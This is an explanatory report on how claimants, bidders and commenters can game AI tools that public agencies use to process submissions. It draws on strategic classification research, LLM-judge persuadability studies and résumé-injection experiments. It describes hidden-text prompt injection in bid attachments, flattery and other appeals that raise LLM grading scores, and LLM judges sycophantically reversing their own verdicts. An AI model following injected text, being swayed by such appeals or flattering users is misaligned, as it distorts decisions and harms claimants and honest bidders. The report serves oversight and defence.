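# How Interested Parties Can Game AI Systems in Public Administration

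## How public bodies use AI to read submissions

Public bodies rely mostly on documents written by others to decide who receives a benefit, which firm wins a contract and what a regulation will require. Many of the writers are interested parties, meaning people, firms or groups that stand to gain or lose from an official decision and can submit material to the body making it. Anything they file is a submission, including claims, bids, comments and attachments. Agencies now use AI to search, summarise, sort or grade submissions for officials.

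When public bodies use AI to read submissions, interested parties can tailor what they write to the AI. Gaming means changing a submission to get a more favourable decision without improving the facts the decision should be based on. People gamed human officials long before this software existed, but AI has its own weaknesses, and because one model may read every file in a programme, a trick that works on one file may work on thousands.

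### One claim, from filing to appeal

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for unemployment insurance in Colorado with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor. They trialled it on historical claims inside a closed computing environment.

Suppose a worker quits and files for unemployment benefits. She has to explain why and how she left, and she writes, among other things, that she worried about staffing and safety. The state notifies her former employer, who may dispute the claim, for instance by alleging that she quit without reason. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether she earned enough in the relevant period and whether she left through no fault of her own. An undisputed layoff needs almost no inquiry, but when a departure is disputed, the adjudicator has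 to question one or both sides, which can take weeks.

This is the first stage at which a model receives the claimant's words. The assistant contains two large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to read and write language. An LLM predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow the text it is given. The agency adds an instruction to the case material, such as to list the points that need follow-up, and the model continues from there. It receives the instruction and the narrative as one run of text, with no firm separation between them. Colorado's topic model takes the worker's and employer's accounts and lists matters to pursue, such as a point where the accounts conflict or a detail that might settle eligibility. Magesh and colleagues give an accusation of falling asleep on the night shift as one example of a topic.

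The adjudicator chooses among the topics and can add instructions. A question-drafting model then writes questions from these and from the claim record, so the claimant's words enter a model again. The adjudicator can reword, delete or add questions before sending them. The claimant's answers go into the file, and the models would process them if another round followed. People do the remaining work, starting with the adjudicator, who decides the claim. The claimant or employer can appeal to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing. Quality-assurance staff also audit a random sample of decisions every quarter.

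No model in this design can grant or refuse a claim, but the topic model still has influence because a remark it misses may never become a question. It is less clear whether the system helps. In a randomised trial, Magesh and colleagues compared questions from the model alone, from adjudicators using it and from adjudicators working unaided. The adjudicators rated the system highly, and its output was better than the historical record. However, it did not improve quality or speed compared with the unaided group, though it may have reduced differences between adjudicators.

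Other programmes add steps that Colorado left out. Many files arrive as scans, so software must first convert the page images into text. A model may then extract a value, such as a diagnosis or a date of death, by copying it into a field. It may summarise the file, which leaves most of the content out. It can also compare the file with a list of requirements and mark each as met or missing, or return a grade or a ranking. An LLM that scores documents or decides between competing arguments is called an LLM judge. A document-processing assistant is an LLM system that reads a case file and prepares a summary, a checklist or a proposed decision for an official. All of these steps depend on the claimant's text, and a distortion at extraction can carry through to all the later steps. Older language software without an LLM does some of the same jobs, and agencies call both "AI".

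### What is in use, and how much it decides

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays compensation for disabilities that stem from military service, runs one of the larger live systems. Its Automated Decision Support tool is part of a $485 million contract, according to The War Horse. VA slides on the US Special Operations Command website describe the process. Software first checks whether a claim qualifies for automation, which depends partly on the veteran's wording. A condition described with the word "tort" does not qualify and goes to a claims processor instead. For claims that qualify, the tool retrieves, extracts and indexes medical and service data, partly from VA medical centres and partly from the veteran's own earlier submissions.

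An employee then decides every disability claim, Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2026, according to FedScoop. Some 600,000 claims were pending, 80% of them in the evidence-gathering phase, where the department mainly uses the tools. Staff also have a search tool for evidence folders, and U.S. Medicine reports that AI fills out the toxic exposure memos that some eligibility decisions require. Such a memo can influence a decision more directly than a search result, since an official may adopt it as written.

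The less of the file an official reads, the less independent the official's decision is. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a review by the department's inspector general, covered an earlier stage of the automation, in which software condensed the evidence into a summary sheet. The sheet carried a note that the system did not check every source of relevant medical information, and staff still had to search the evidence themselves. If the VA employees' accounts in Hogan's *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (2026) are right, this duty has not kept out errors by the automated tool that can delay or deny benefits.

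For some survivors' claims, the software produces the decision. When a family claims compensation for a death connected to military service, the tool extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, and coded rules use the data to determine the outcome. If the claim is granted, the tool generates the decision and a letter goes to the family, Task & Purpose explained. The rules make the decision rather than an LLM, but a false value that got through extraction could lead directly to a payment. Inspectors found errors, and the VA's own quality staff agreed with them, according to VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). This does not contradict Orifici, whose assurance covered disability claims.

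Official inventories are a poor guide to how much AI is in use. The VA listed 367 uses for 2025, across health care and benefits, but MeriTalk counted only 138 as deployed. Another 21 were pilots, 136 were in development or acquisition, and the VA had retired 72.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses AI mostly to help people find information. The agency receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, and one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, around 80% of them unstructured, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). The agency's medical-record tool, IMAGEN, relies on natural language processing and predictive analytics. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes how it converts clinical text into data so that an examiner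 can locate the relevant visits, reports and laboratory results. IMAGEN is deployed, but in 2025 only some of the state examiners who make the initial decisions used it. The National Academy of Social Insurance classed most of the agency's AI as traditional and listed LLMs among the technologies SSA was exploring, with drafting decisions as one possible future use. A federal investment of $1.98 million, which began in October 2024, pays for improvements to IMAGEN and the case-processing system. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists the expected savings, not measured ones.

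A disability claimant's own words have less direct influence at SSA than in Colorado. SSA's slides in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026) state that objective evidence from an acceptable medical source, such as a licensed physician, must establish that an impairment exists, and that a claimant's statement of symptoms cannot. Once that evidence is in place, examiners consider everything relevant, including the claimant's reports. Anyone hoping to influence what IMAGEN finds would therefore target the medical record, which includes doctors' notes of what patients tell them. According to Robles's *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (2026), SSA can receive records by post, fax or portal upload, and also through a health data exchange that delivers structured files within seconds or minutes. A claimant has little chance to alter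 a file that comes directly from a hospital's system.

In procurement, the clearest disclosures come from the US military. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a Special Operations Command solicitation under which AI may summarise proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk." Only government personnel make the final judgements, and the system does not save the reports it generates. Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, objects that when an agency weighs quality against price, strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. The objection is much stronger if evaluators start from the AI's list than if they write their own first. Because the reports are not saved, a losing bidder would struggle to find out which happened.

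It is unclear how common the practice is. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reports that, according to the Defense Department, AI has assisted the department's evaluators in several recent competitions. The article also covers a lawsuit in which the losing bidder, Trax, alleges that the Army misused AI. The U.S. Army's *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements* describes an Army contracting team that already uses a closed AI system to simplify its evaluations. Other tools are still being researched. In April 2026, the Army awarded a contract worth up to $2 million, listed by HigherGov, to develop AI for proposal evaluation over 18 months.

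*Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026) found only a handful of solicitations that warn bidders about AI evaluation, all from the Defense Department, which is exempt from the White House memoranda on the subject. Civilian agencies listed more than 50 AI uses related to procurement or administration, but labelled only one "high-impact", the category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or material effects. Timm, who litigates bid protests, takes this as evasion. The count is also consistent with agencies using AI to draft documents and leaving people to judge bids. No federal acquisition rule yet governs the use of AI in bid evaluation, as Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) noted in October.

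US agencies use AI for a narrower task in rulemaking. When an agency proposes a regulation, it invites public comments and sometimes receives enormous numbers of them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Department of Transportation's AI plans describe a similar tool that sorts comments and detects their sentiment. These tools make no decision about the rule itself, but officials who worked only from the tallies would miss commenters' cost estimates and legal objections, because a label of "oppose" doesn't record them.

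Evidence from outside the United States is patchier. Red.es, the Spanish state body behind digitalisation grants for small firms, uses AI in checking grants, but too little is known about how much the AI decides to class it as either a deployed tool or a pilot. Albania's 2025 announcement of Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement, went much further than anything described above.

### Procurement, benefits and rulemaking compared

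| | Procurement | Benefits | Rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Competing firms | Claimants, with their doctors and representatives; employers too in unemployment insurance | Anyone, from trade associations to individuals |
| What they gain | A contract, sometimes worth hundreds of millions of dollars | A payment, which may continue for years | A rule that is stricter, looser or dropped |
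| Does an opponent answer them? | Not during evaluation; rivals do not see one another's bids | The employer can in unemployment insurance; usually nobody in a disability claim | Opponents can file comments of their own, but need not address anyone else's |
| Who can challenge the result | A losing bidder, through a bid protest (a formal challenge to the award) or a lawsuit | The claimant; the employer too in unemployment insurance | People or groups whom the rule harms, in court |

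These differences affect who would notice gaming. A losing bidder has the money and motive to look for it, but can do so only after the award. A disability claimant will contest a wrongful refusal, but no opposing party is there to contest a wrongful grant, so it comes to light only if the agency audits its own work. A misread comment may go unnoticed by anyone, since most commenters never learn how the agency classified their comments.

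### Advocacy, tailoring, deception and covert instruction

Most attempts to influence the reader are proper. Lawful advocacy means presenting a case as strongly as the facts allow. For example, a representative helps the examiner by pointing to the three pages, out of a thousand, that show how far a claimant can walk.

Tailoring means fitting a submission to what the reader is looking for. A bidder might arrange a proposal under the solicitation's own headings and repeat its terms, so that a compliance check finds every requirement. This is ordinary good practice, and it becomes gaming only when the wording improves the result without any change in the offer. It can be hard to tell the two apart. Timm describes an award by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, at a 15% price premium, to a firm that said it would use Google's Gemini AI to keep documents up to date. The published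 criteria did not mention AI, but the Government Accountability Office, which hears bid protests, accepted the link between them and the promised tool. If the firm really uses the tool, its offer is different, but a later bidder might add the same sentence only because it seems to score well, with no plan to change how the work gets done.

Deception means submitting false information, as when a bidder claims experience it does not have. The lawyer Zach Prince, in Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026), urges contractors to distinguish a bidder's material misrepresentation from faults in the agency's evaluation. AI blurs that distinction somewhat, since a false statement may succeed only because a tool failed to check it.

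Interested parties can try to influence a model with hidden instructions instead of facts or arguments. A bidder might add text to an attachment, in the same colour as the page, that tells the model to favour the bid. An official would see blank space, but text-extraction software may pick up the hidden words and pass them to the model with the rest of the document. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material an LLM reads so that the model treats it as an instruction rather than data. Unlike a false claim of experience, the hidden text may contain no claim that an official could check against a record.

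## Adapting to known criteria

An interested party who knows what an agency rewards often doesn't need false claims or hidden instructions to game an AI system. Solicitations list their evaluation factors and benefit forms reveal which facts matter, so a bidder or claimant can change a submission to fit. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and change their features in response. Researchers developed it for scoring formulas rather than LLMs, but it helps explain when adaptation does harm and to whom.

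### A game between an agency and a claimant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model, starting with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory count books when it chooses pupils. Once parents found out, they could fill the attic with unread books, which would raise the count without making their children any better prepared.

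In the model, the agency moves first and announces a rule, f. A person with features x then picks new features, x′, to maximize f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is the value of the decision the person would get and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing from x to x′. Someone who would be accepted anyway changes nothing, while someone who would be refused makes the least costly change that leads to acceptance, provided it costs less than acceptance is worth. The agency wants its decisions to be right about the original x, so its best rule is the one that is most accurate after everyone has responded.

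How hard that rule is to find depends on the costs of adapting. In the simplest case, each state has a price and moving from one to another costs the difference, as with buying 50 more books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough on large problems. Their method also assumes that the agency knows the costs and that everyone faces the same ones, and an agency can rarely rely on either assumption.

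### Why a rule that fits past cases fails

An agency usually builds a scoring rule from old cases, giving weight to the features that went with the right decision. Once the rule takes effect, people have a reason to alter those features, which the people in the old cases did not. This does harm mainly because some people can raise their scores more than others, so a high score may reflect either real need or skill at raising scores. If everyone could raise their scores by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the agency could raise the cutoff.

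Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a rule based on three behaviours, where the best predictor was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour, the usual remedy in industry, reduced the error only to about 1,500. The next round of retraining raised it again, and the rule kept alternating between heavy and light weight on the easily changed behaviour. A rule designed to anticipate the response had a higher error on the original data, 7.27, but an error of only 6.86 in use. The researchers chose settings that made manipulation matter a great deal, so the error sizes are a poor guide to real programmes, but the simulation shows that repeated retraining can fail to produce a stable rule.

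### A worked example

Suppose a benefit worth 600 goes to anyone who scores at least 50 points for need, and that 50 is the right threshold for true scores. Some claimants can raise their score for 80 per point, perhaps because an adviser knows which documents to add. Others have to spend 300 per point. Nobody will spend more than the benefit is worth, so low-cost claimants can raise their scores by up to 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 points and high-cost claimants by up to 600 ÷ 300 = 2 points.

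With the cutoff at 50, low-cost claimants qualify with true scores as low as 42.5. The agency can offset this by raising the cutoff to 57.5, which low-cost claimants can reach only if their true score is at least 50. However, high-cost claimants need a true score of at least 55.5 to reach the new cutoff, so those with true scores between 50 and 55.5 no longer get a benefit they are entitled to.

| Cutoff | Low-cost claimants wrongly accepted | High-cost claimants wrongly accepted | High-cost claimants wrongly refused |
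|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | True scores from 42.5 to 50 | True scores from 48 to 50 | None |
| 52 | True scores from 44.5 to 50 | None | None |
| 55 | True scores from 47.5 to 50 | None | True scores from 50 to 53 |
| 57.5 | None | None | True scores from 50 to 55.5 |

Between 52 and 57.5, each extra point on the cutoff excludes another point's worth of both undeserving low-cost claimants and deserving high-cost claimants. The two bands of error add up to 5.5 points wherever the cutoff falls in this range, so the agency can only shift errors from one group to the other. If it counts all mistakes equally and most claimants have low costs, it will choose 57.5. A separate cutoff for each group would remove the errors, but the agency would have to know each claimant's costs.

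Some people who do get the benefit also lose out. At a cutoff of 57.5, a low-cost claimant with a true score of 53.5 has to spend 320 to get a benefit she was already entitled to. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same effect in an example where the cutoff rises from 50 to 52. The new cutoff classifies everyone correctly, but some qualified people now have to make an extra effort to pass.

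### Unequal costs

The example is a simple case of a general result. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups, one of which always finds the same change at least as hard to make as the other does, whether the difficulty is money, time, knowledge or connections. Its illustration is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where some families can afford coaching and repeat attempts. The paper assumes that the agency must apply one rule to everyone, since the law often forbids separate rules for protected groups. The agency's best rule then wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged one, even if the agency knows how hard the change is for each person. At either end of the range in the worked example, only one of these errors occurs, but the group that can change more easily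 still has the advantage.

The agency could subsidize high-cost claimants, for instance by paying for advisers, but Hu and colleagues found cases where a subsidy leaves both groups worse off. The worked example can produce one. Suppose most claimants have high costs, so the agency sets the cutoff at 52. It then offers to pay half of what high-cost claimants spend on raising their scores. Each point now costs them 150, so they can raise their scores by up to 4 points. The agency raises the cutoff to 54 to keep out people with true scores below 50. A high-cost claimant with a true score of 51 used to buy one point for 300 and now has to buy three for 450. A low-cost claimant with a true score of 52 used to pay nothing and now pays 160. Only the agency gains, because it makes fewer mistakes.

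Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt reached similar conclusions in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Hu and colleagues summarise that work as showing that an institution has to trade accuracy against "social burden", a measure of what people spend on adapting, and that strict thresholds burden the disadvantaged group more. In public administration, adapting is likely to be hardest for claimants without a representative and small firms without a bid-writing team. These results are theoretical, though, and how much they matter depends on how much harder it really is for some parties to adapt than for others.

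### Colombia's poverty score

The best-documented case in public benefits predates LLMs. In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score called SISBEN to allocate welfare. Municipal staff interviewed households, and a computer program turned their answers about utilities, housing, education and family make-up into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, so gaming the system meant lowering the score.

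*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in urban areas. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials learned how the program calculated the score. The distribution of scores then developed a sharp break exactly at the eligibility threshold of 47. There was no such break in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which families had nothing to gain from a low score. In some municipalities, unusually many families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people falsified the answers rather than the scores.

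Much of the evidence points to local politicians. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and an extra vote was worth more. It also appeared to be smaller where more community organisations and newspaper readers were watching. In terms of the model, a mayor's office that handled the data could change a family's score at very little cost. Claimants may have joined in, since Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding assets and even borrowing children. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya study described below, cites Camacho and Conover for an estimate that the amount at stake equalled 7% of the national health and social security budget.

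The timing and exact location of the break leave few explanations other than the formula's release, although this cannot be proved because the release was not random. People also manipulated the system while the formula was little known. Many then believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held more interviews around elections.

### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment that did vary disclosure at random. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders in Kenya do to set credit limits. To estimate how hard each behaviour was to change, the researchers gave participants a flat payment in some weeks and paid them for changing one behaviour, such as sending more texts, in others. The number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment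 than the number of people called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, a narrower gap than in the worked example, where the figures were 80 and 300.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some saw the exact rule and a calculator that showed how much each change would earn them, while others knew only the goal. The researchers also varied the rule. A standard rule gave weight to whatever had predicted the trait in the past. A "strategy-robust" rule also accounted for how hard each behavior had been measured to be to change, so it gave outgoing texts about a quarter of the weight that the standard income rule did.

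Participants who knew only the goal often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Disclosing the standard rules raised their typical payment error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The robust rules had an error of $4.13 when disclosed, 9.3% higher than the error of the standard rules when kept secret. The robust rules' advantage under disclosure was statistically significant across all traits together, but for income alone it could have been due to chance.

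This is good evidence that rule design can prevent much of the harm from openness, but the test conditions were easy. The rules used at most three features, and the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Participants stood to gain a few dollars a week, while a contract or a lifelong benefit would justify far more effort. The method also depends on knowing what each change costs people. When the researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess these costs, the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs from the experiment. Estimating the cost of each possible change to a written narrative would probably be even harder for an agency.

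### When polish costs nothing

A clear proposal that closely fit the job used to suggest that a firm had staff who understood the work and had time for it. Economists call this a signal, and it works as long as it is easier to produce for those who have the quality it indicates. Björkegren and colleagues note that gaming can even make predictions more accurate if the people who find it easy are also the ones the agency wants to select. LLMs weaken this signal because a firm that has never done such work can now produce a fluent proposal almost as easily as one that has.

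This could make decisions fairer, within limits. Suppose drafting tools reduce the cost of a point in the worked example to 60 for everyone. All claimants can then raise their scores by 10 points, and a cutoff of 60 sorts them correctly, with no group at a disadvantage. But if the cost falls to 10, everyone can add 60 points. The agency would need a cutoff of 110, which does not exist on a 100-point scale. A claimant with a true score of 40 could get full marks, so the score would no longer separate those who qualify from many who don't.

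Hiring offers some evidence of what happens when everyone adopts the same easy trick. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs rank ten invented résumés, all with the same experience, for an IT support job. Adding a sentence of general praise to one résumé, without any new qualification, moved it up by about four places on average under DeepSeek-V3.2 and by less than one under GPT-4o-mini. The benefit under DeepSeek shrank as more résumés carried the praise, and it had nearly vanished when about 80% did. Ranks add up to a fixed total, so any average gain for eight candidates means an average loss four times as large for the other two. Applicants may therefore feel forced to add praise even when it no longer helps anyone get ahead.

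The same study tested pools in which half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. Under DeepSeek, the praise sometimes lifted a less experienced candidate above a more experienced one. A single boast only roughly approximates a whole submission drafted by an LLM, and having two models rank invented résumés is very different from evaluating real bids. Still, bidders, like job applicants, compete on documents they write about themselves. If good prose no longer shows that a bidder is competent, evaluators have reason to rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as records of past contracts, site visits and live demonstrations. That shift would disadvantage capable new firms, which have no past contracts to show.

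### Should agencies keep their criteria secret?

The Colombian and Kenyan studies both lend support to keeping decision rules secret. Scores in Colombia bunched at the cutoff once officials had the formula, and participants in Kenya who could not see the rule were poor at gaming it. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would still work after publication, but they accepted that some classifiers might work well only if kept secret.

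The main weakness of secrecy is that it may not last. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals over several months. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) treats this kind of inference as the normal response to a secret rule, with applicants estimating the rule from whatever data they have. A consultant who has handled hundreds of claims has far more data than someone filing a first one, so secrecy can make gaming more unfair by widening the gap in how easily applicants can game the system.

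LLMs make it easier for applicants to guess how to raise their scores when they know the criteria but not their weights. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including public assistance and hiring. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each applicant should divide effort among features such as education and working hours, without showing the models the decision rule. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much as the standard theoretical response, calculated from the rule itself. Real gains could be smaller, because the simulated applicants followed the advice exactly and the researchers decided how hard each feature was to change. But the result suggests that when the relevant features are obvious, hiding their weights does little to prevent gaming. If an agency scores bids with a commercial LLM,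 a bidder may also be able to test drafts on the same model before submitting one.

Secrecy also hurts honest people. A claimant who does not know that a fact is decisive may leave it out, and a firm that does not know what the buyer wants cannot offer it. Adding randomness to the rule would make gaming less predictable, but Björkegren and colleagues object that people would then not know how the agency judges them. In any case, the law often requires some disclosure.

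Whether an agency should publish a criterion depends largely on whether meeting it improves what the agency cares about. Xie and colleagues distinguish features that change a person's real qualification from those that change only the score. If a solicitation rewards a shorter repair time and the contract enforces it, publication leads firms to offer the faster repairs the agency wants. If the agency rewards a certain phrase or a longer safety plan, publication leads firms to add the phrase or lengthen the plan. Secrecy would only delay this, so the agency does better to drop such a criterion or give it less weight. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the checks that select files for a fraud audit. Honest claimants do not need to know these checks to support their claims, and the agency can change them before outsiders have seen enough outcomes to work them out.

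## Persuasive framing and the quality of advocacy

An agency with good criteria still has to judge arguments about how they apply. An adjudicator may have to decide whether unsafe staffing justified quitting a job, and a well-written letter can make either answer look right. A fair decision-maker has to be open to such letters, because the right to be heard means little if nothing a party writes can change the result. But if the better writer usually wins, the outcome depends on who could afford help. Persuadability is how much a decision-maker's answer depends on who argues and how well, when the facts and law stay the same.

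### Fifteen cases that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured persuadability on legal disputes that have no agreed answer. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, because competent experts had disagreed about them. Five came from each of the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court.

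GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case and was told to stay faithful to the facts. The researchers then tested 20 LLM judges, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two judges. In each trial, a judge received a neutral summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The advocates were assigned sides at random across 24,000 trials, so if a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time.

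For any two advocates, the measure is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the two do equally well, to 0.5, when one always wins. For a judge's average persuadability, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences for all six pairings of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

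All 20 judges were persuadable. Their average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. The average scores are slightly too high because the formula counts every difference as positive, so chance alone would give a score of around 0.04 with about 100 trials per pairing.

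The table shows seven of the judges. The first two columns come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts of the case and the legal question.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed when the sides swapped order | Verdicts that changed after an argument for the other side alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
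| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A low average can mean that a judge reaches its own verdict and keeps to it, or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano at its minimal setting had the lowest average, so an agency choosing a model by the average alone would have picked it, but swapping the order of the two sides changed 58% of its verdicts.

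### Order and one-sided argument

Reversing the order of the arguments, which has no legal significance, changed at least 11% of each judge's verdicts. Some judges consistently favoured the side presented first and some the side presented second, while others changed their verdicts without favouring either position. Part of the effect is ordinary inconsistency, since the judges did not always repeat their answers even when they read no arguments. For most judges, however, reversing the order changed far more verdicts than this inconsistency would explain.

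Suttle and Lillis also tested what happens when only one side argues, as in most benefit claims. They first had each judge decide from the facts alone, then gave it an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected. The large proprietary models changed their verdicts in 7% to 19% of these trials. The large open-weight models, which an agency can run on its own computers, changed theirs in 74% to 93%. This is awkward for public bodies, because security concerns may lead them to prefer open-weight models. Developers have since released newer models, so an agency would need to repeat the test on any model it meant to use.

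The results changed again when the judge could see its own earlier decision alongside the new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning reversed itself in 55% of trials instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning reversed itself slightly less often, in 11% of trials instead of 17%. An assistant that helps with reconsiderations could be in the same position as these judges if its input includes its own first recommendation and the claimant's objection. With some models, the agency would therefore do better to leave the first recommendation out.

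### Better law or better prose?

An advocate may improve a decision by raising a point the judge would have missed, but changing the result only by wording the same point more attractively is close to gaming. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two effects by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If strong advocates did better because of their legal content, this help should have narrowed the gap between them and weak advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but not by a statistically significant amount for any of them.

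They then set an advocate with the summary against the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but its win rate ranged only from 51% to 68%, and just one result was significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). But the comparisons used only two advocate models and the same 15 cases, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes.

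A third test compared US and Irish cases. LLMs probably contain more information about US law than Irish law, and most judges were more persuadable on the US cases. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that legal substance matters, since a judge with more information about the law can better recognise a good legal argument. With five cases per country, though, the difference could also come from the cases themselves. Overall, legal content seems to have some effect, but the study cannot show how much of the advocates' success came from style.

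The human evaluation was inconclusive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Like the LLM judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, where the LLM judges consistently ranked it. The LLM judges therefore seem to respond to something that these two readers did not value.

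The number of points in an argument had no consistent effect either. The side that made more points won 55% to 59% of the time with the Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro. Padding a proposal with extra arguments could therefore hurt a bidder's chances.

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same cases, so their results cannot show whether an LLM is more persuadable than the official it would assist. They regard the acceptable level of persuadability as a political question that depends partly on how a justice system should treat people who argue badly. Skill in arguing may also matter more in real submissions than in these trials, because every LLM judge in the study had a neutral summary of the facts, whereas in a benefit claim the claimant's own account is often part of the evidence.

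### Appeals that add no argument

Some persuasive language has no bearing on the merits at all. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested it on mathematics, where a wrong solution stays wrong however politely its author presents it. They took problems from six test sets, produced solutions with deliberate errors and had 14 LLM judges score them from 0 to 5. They then added one of seven appeals to each solution:

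- consistency, which claims that the judge has approved similar work before
- majority, which claims that most people agree
- flattery
- reciprocity, which asks the judge to reward the author's effort
- pity
- authority, which claims that an expert has checked the work
- identity, which links the answer to the judge's supposed devotion to logic.

A single persuasive appeal raised the AI judges' scores by up to 8%. The largest increase came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave an average score of 3.88 on one test set without the appeal to consistency and 4.19 with it. A shift of this size would matter mainly for a submission close to a cutoff or a rival's score. Combining two appeals had a larger effect, up to about 11% on one of the smaller judges. Instructing the judges to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals but not others.

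Hwang and colleagues calculated each appeal's average effect from only the cases in which the score went up, so the published averages can overstate the effect. Their detailed scores cover 24 cases per appeal, from four judges on six test sets. Pity has a published gain of 0.9%, but it raised the score in only seven of the 24 cases and lowered scores by about 1% on average across all of them. The majority appeal likewise goes from a published gain of 1.4% to a loss of 0.7%. The appeal to consistency still has an average gain of 3.2% across all cases, close to the published 3.55%. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four judges, gave a lower score in 28 of its 42 comparisons, so with that judge the appeals hurt the person making them more often than they helped.

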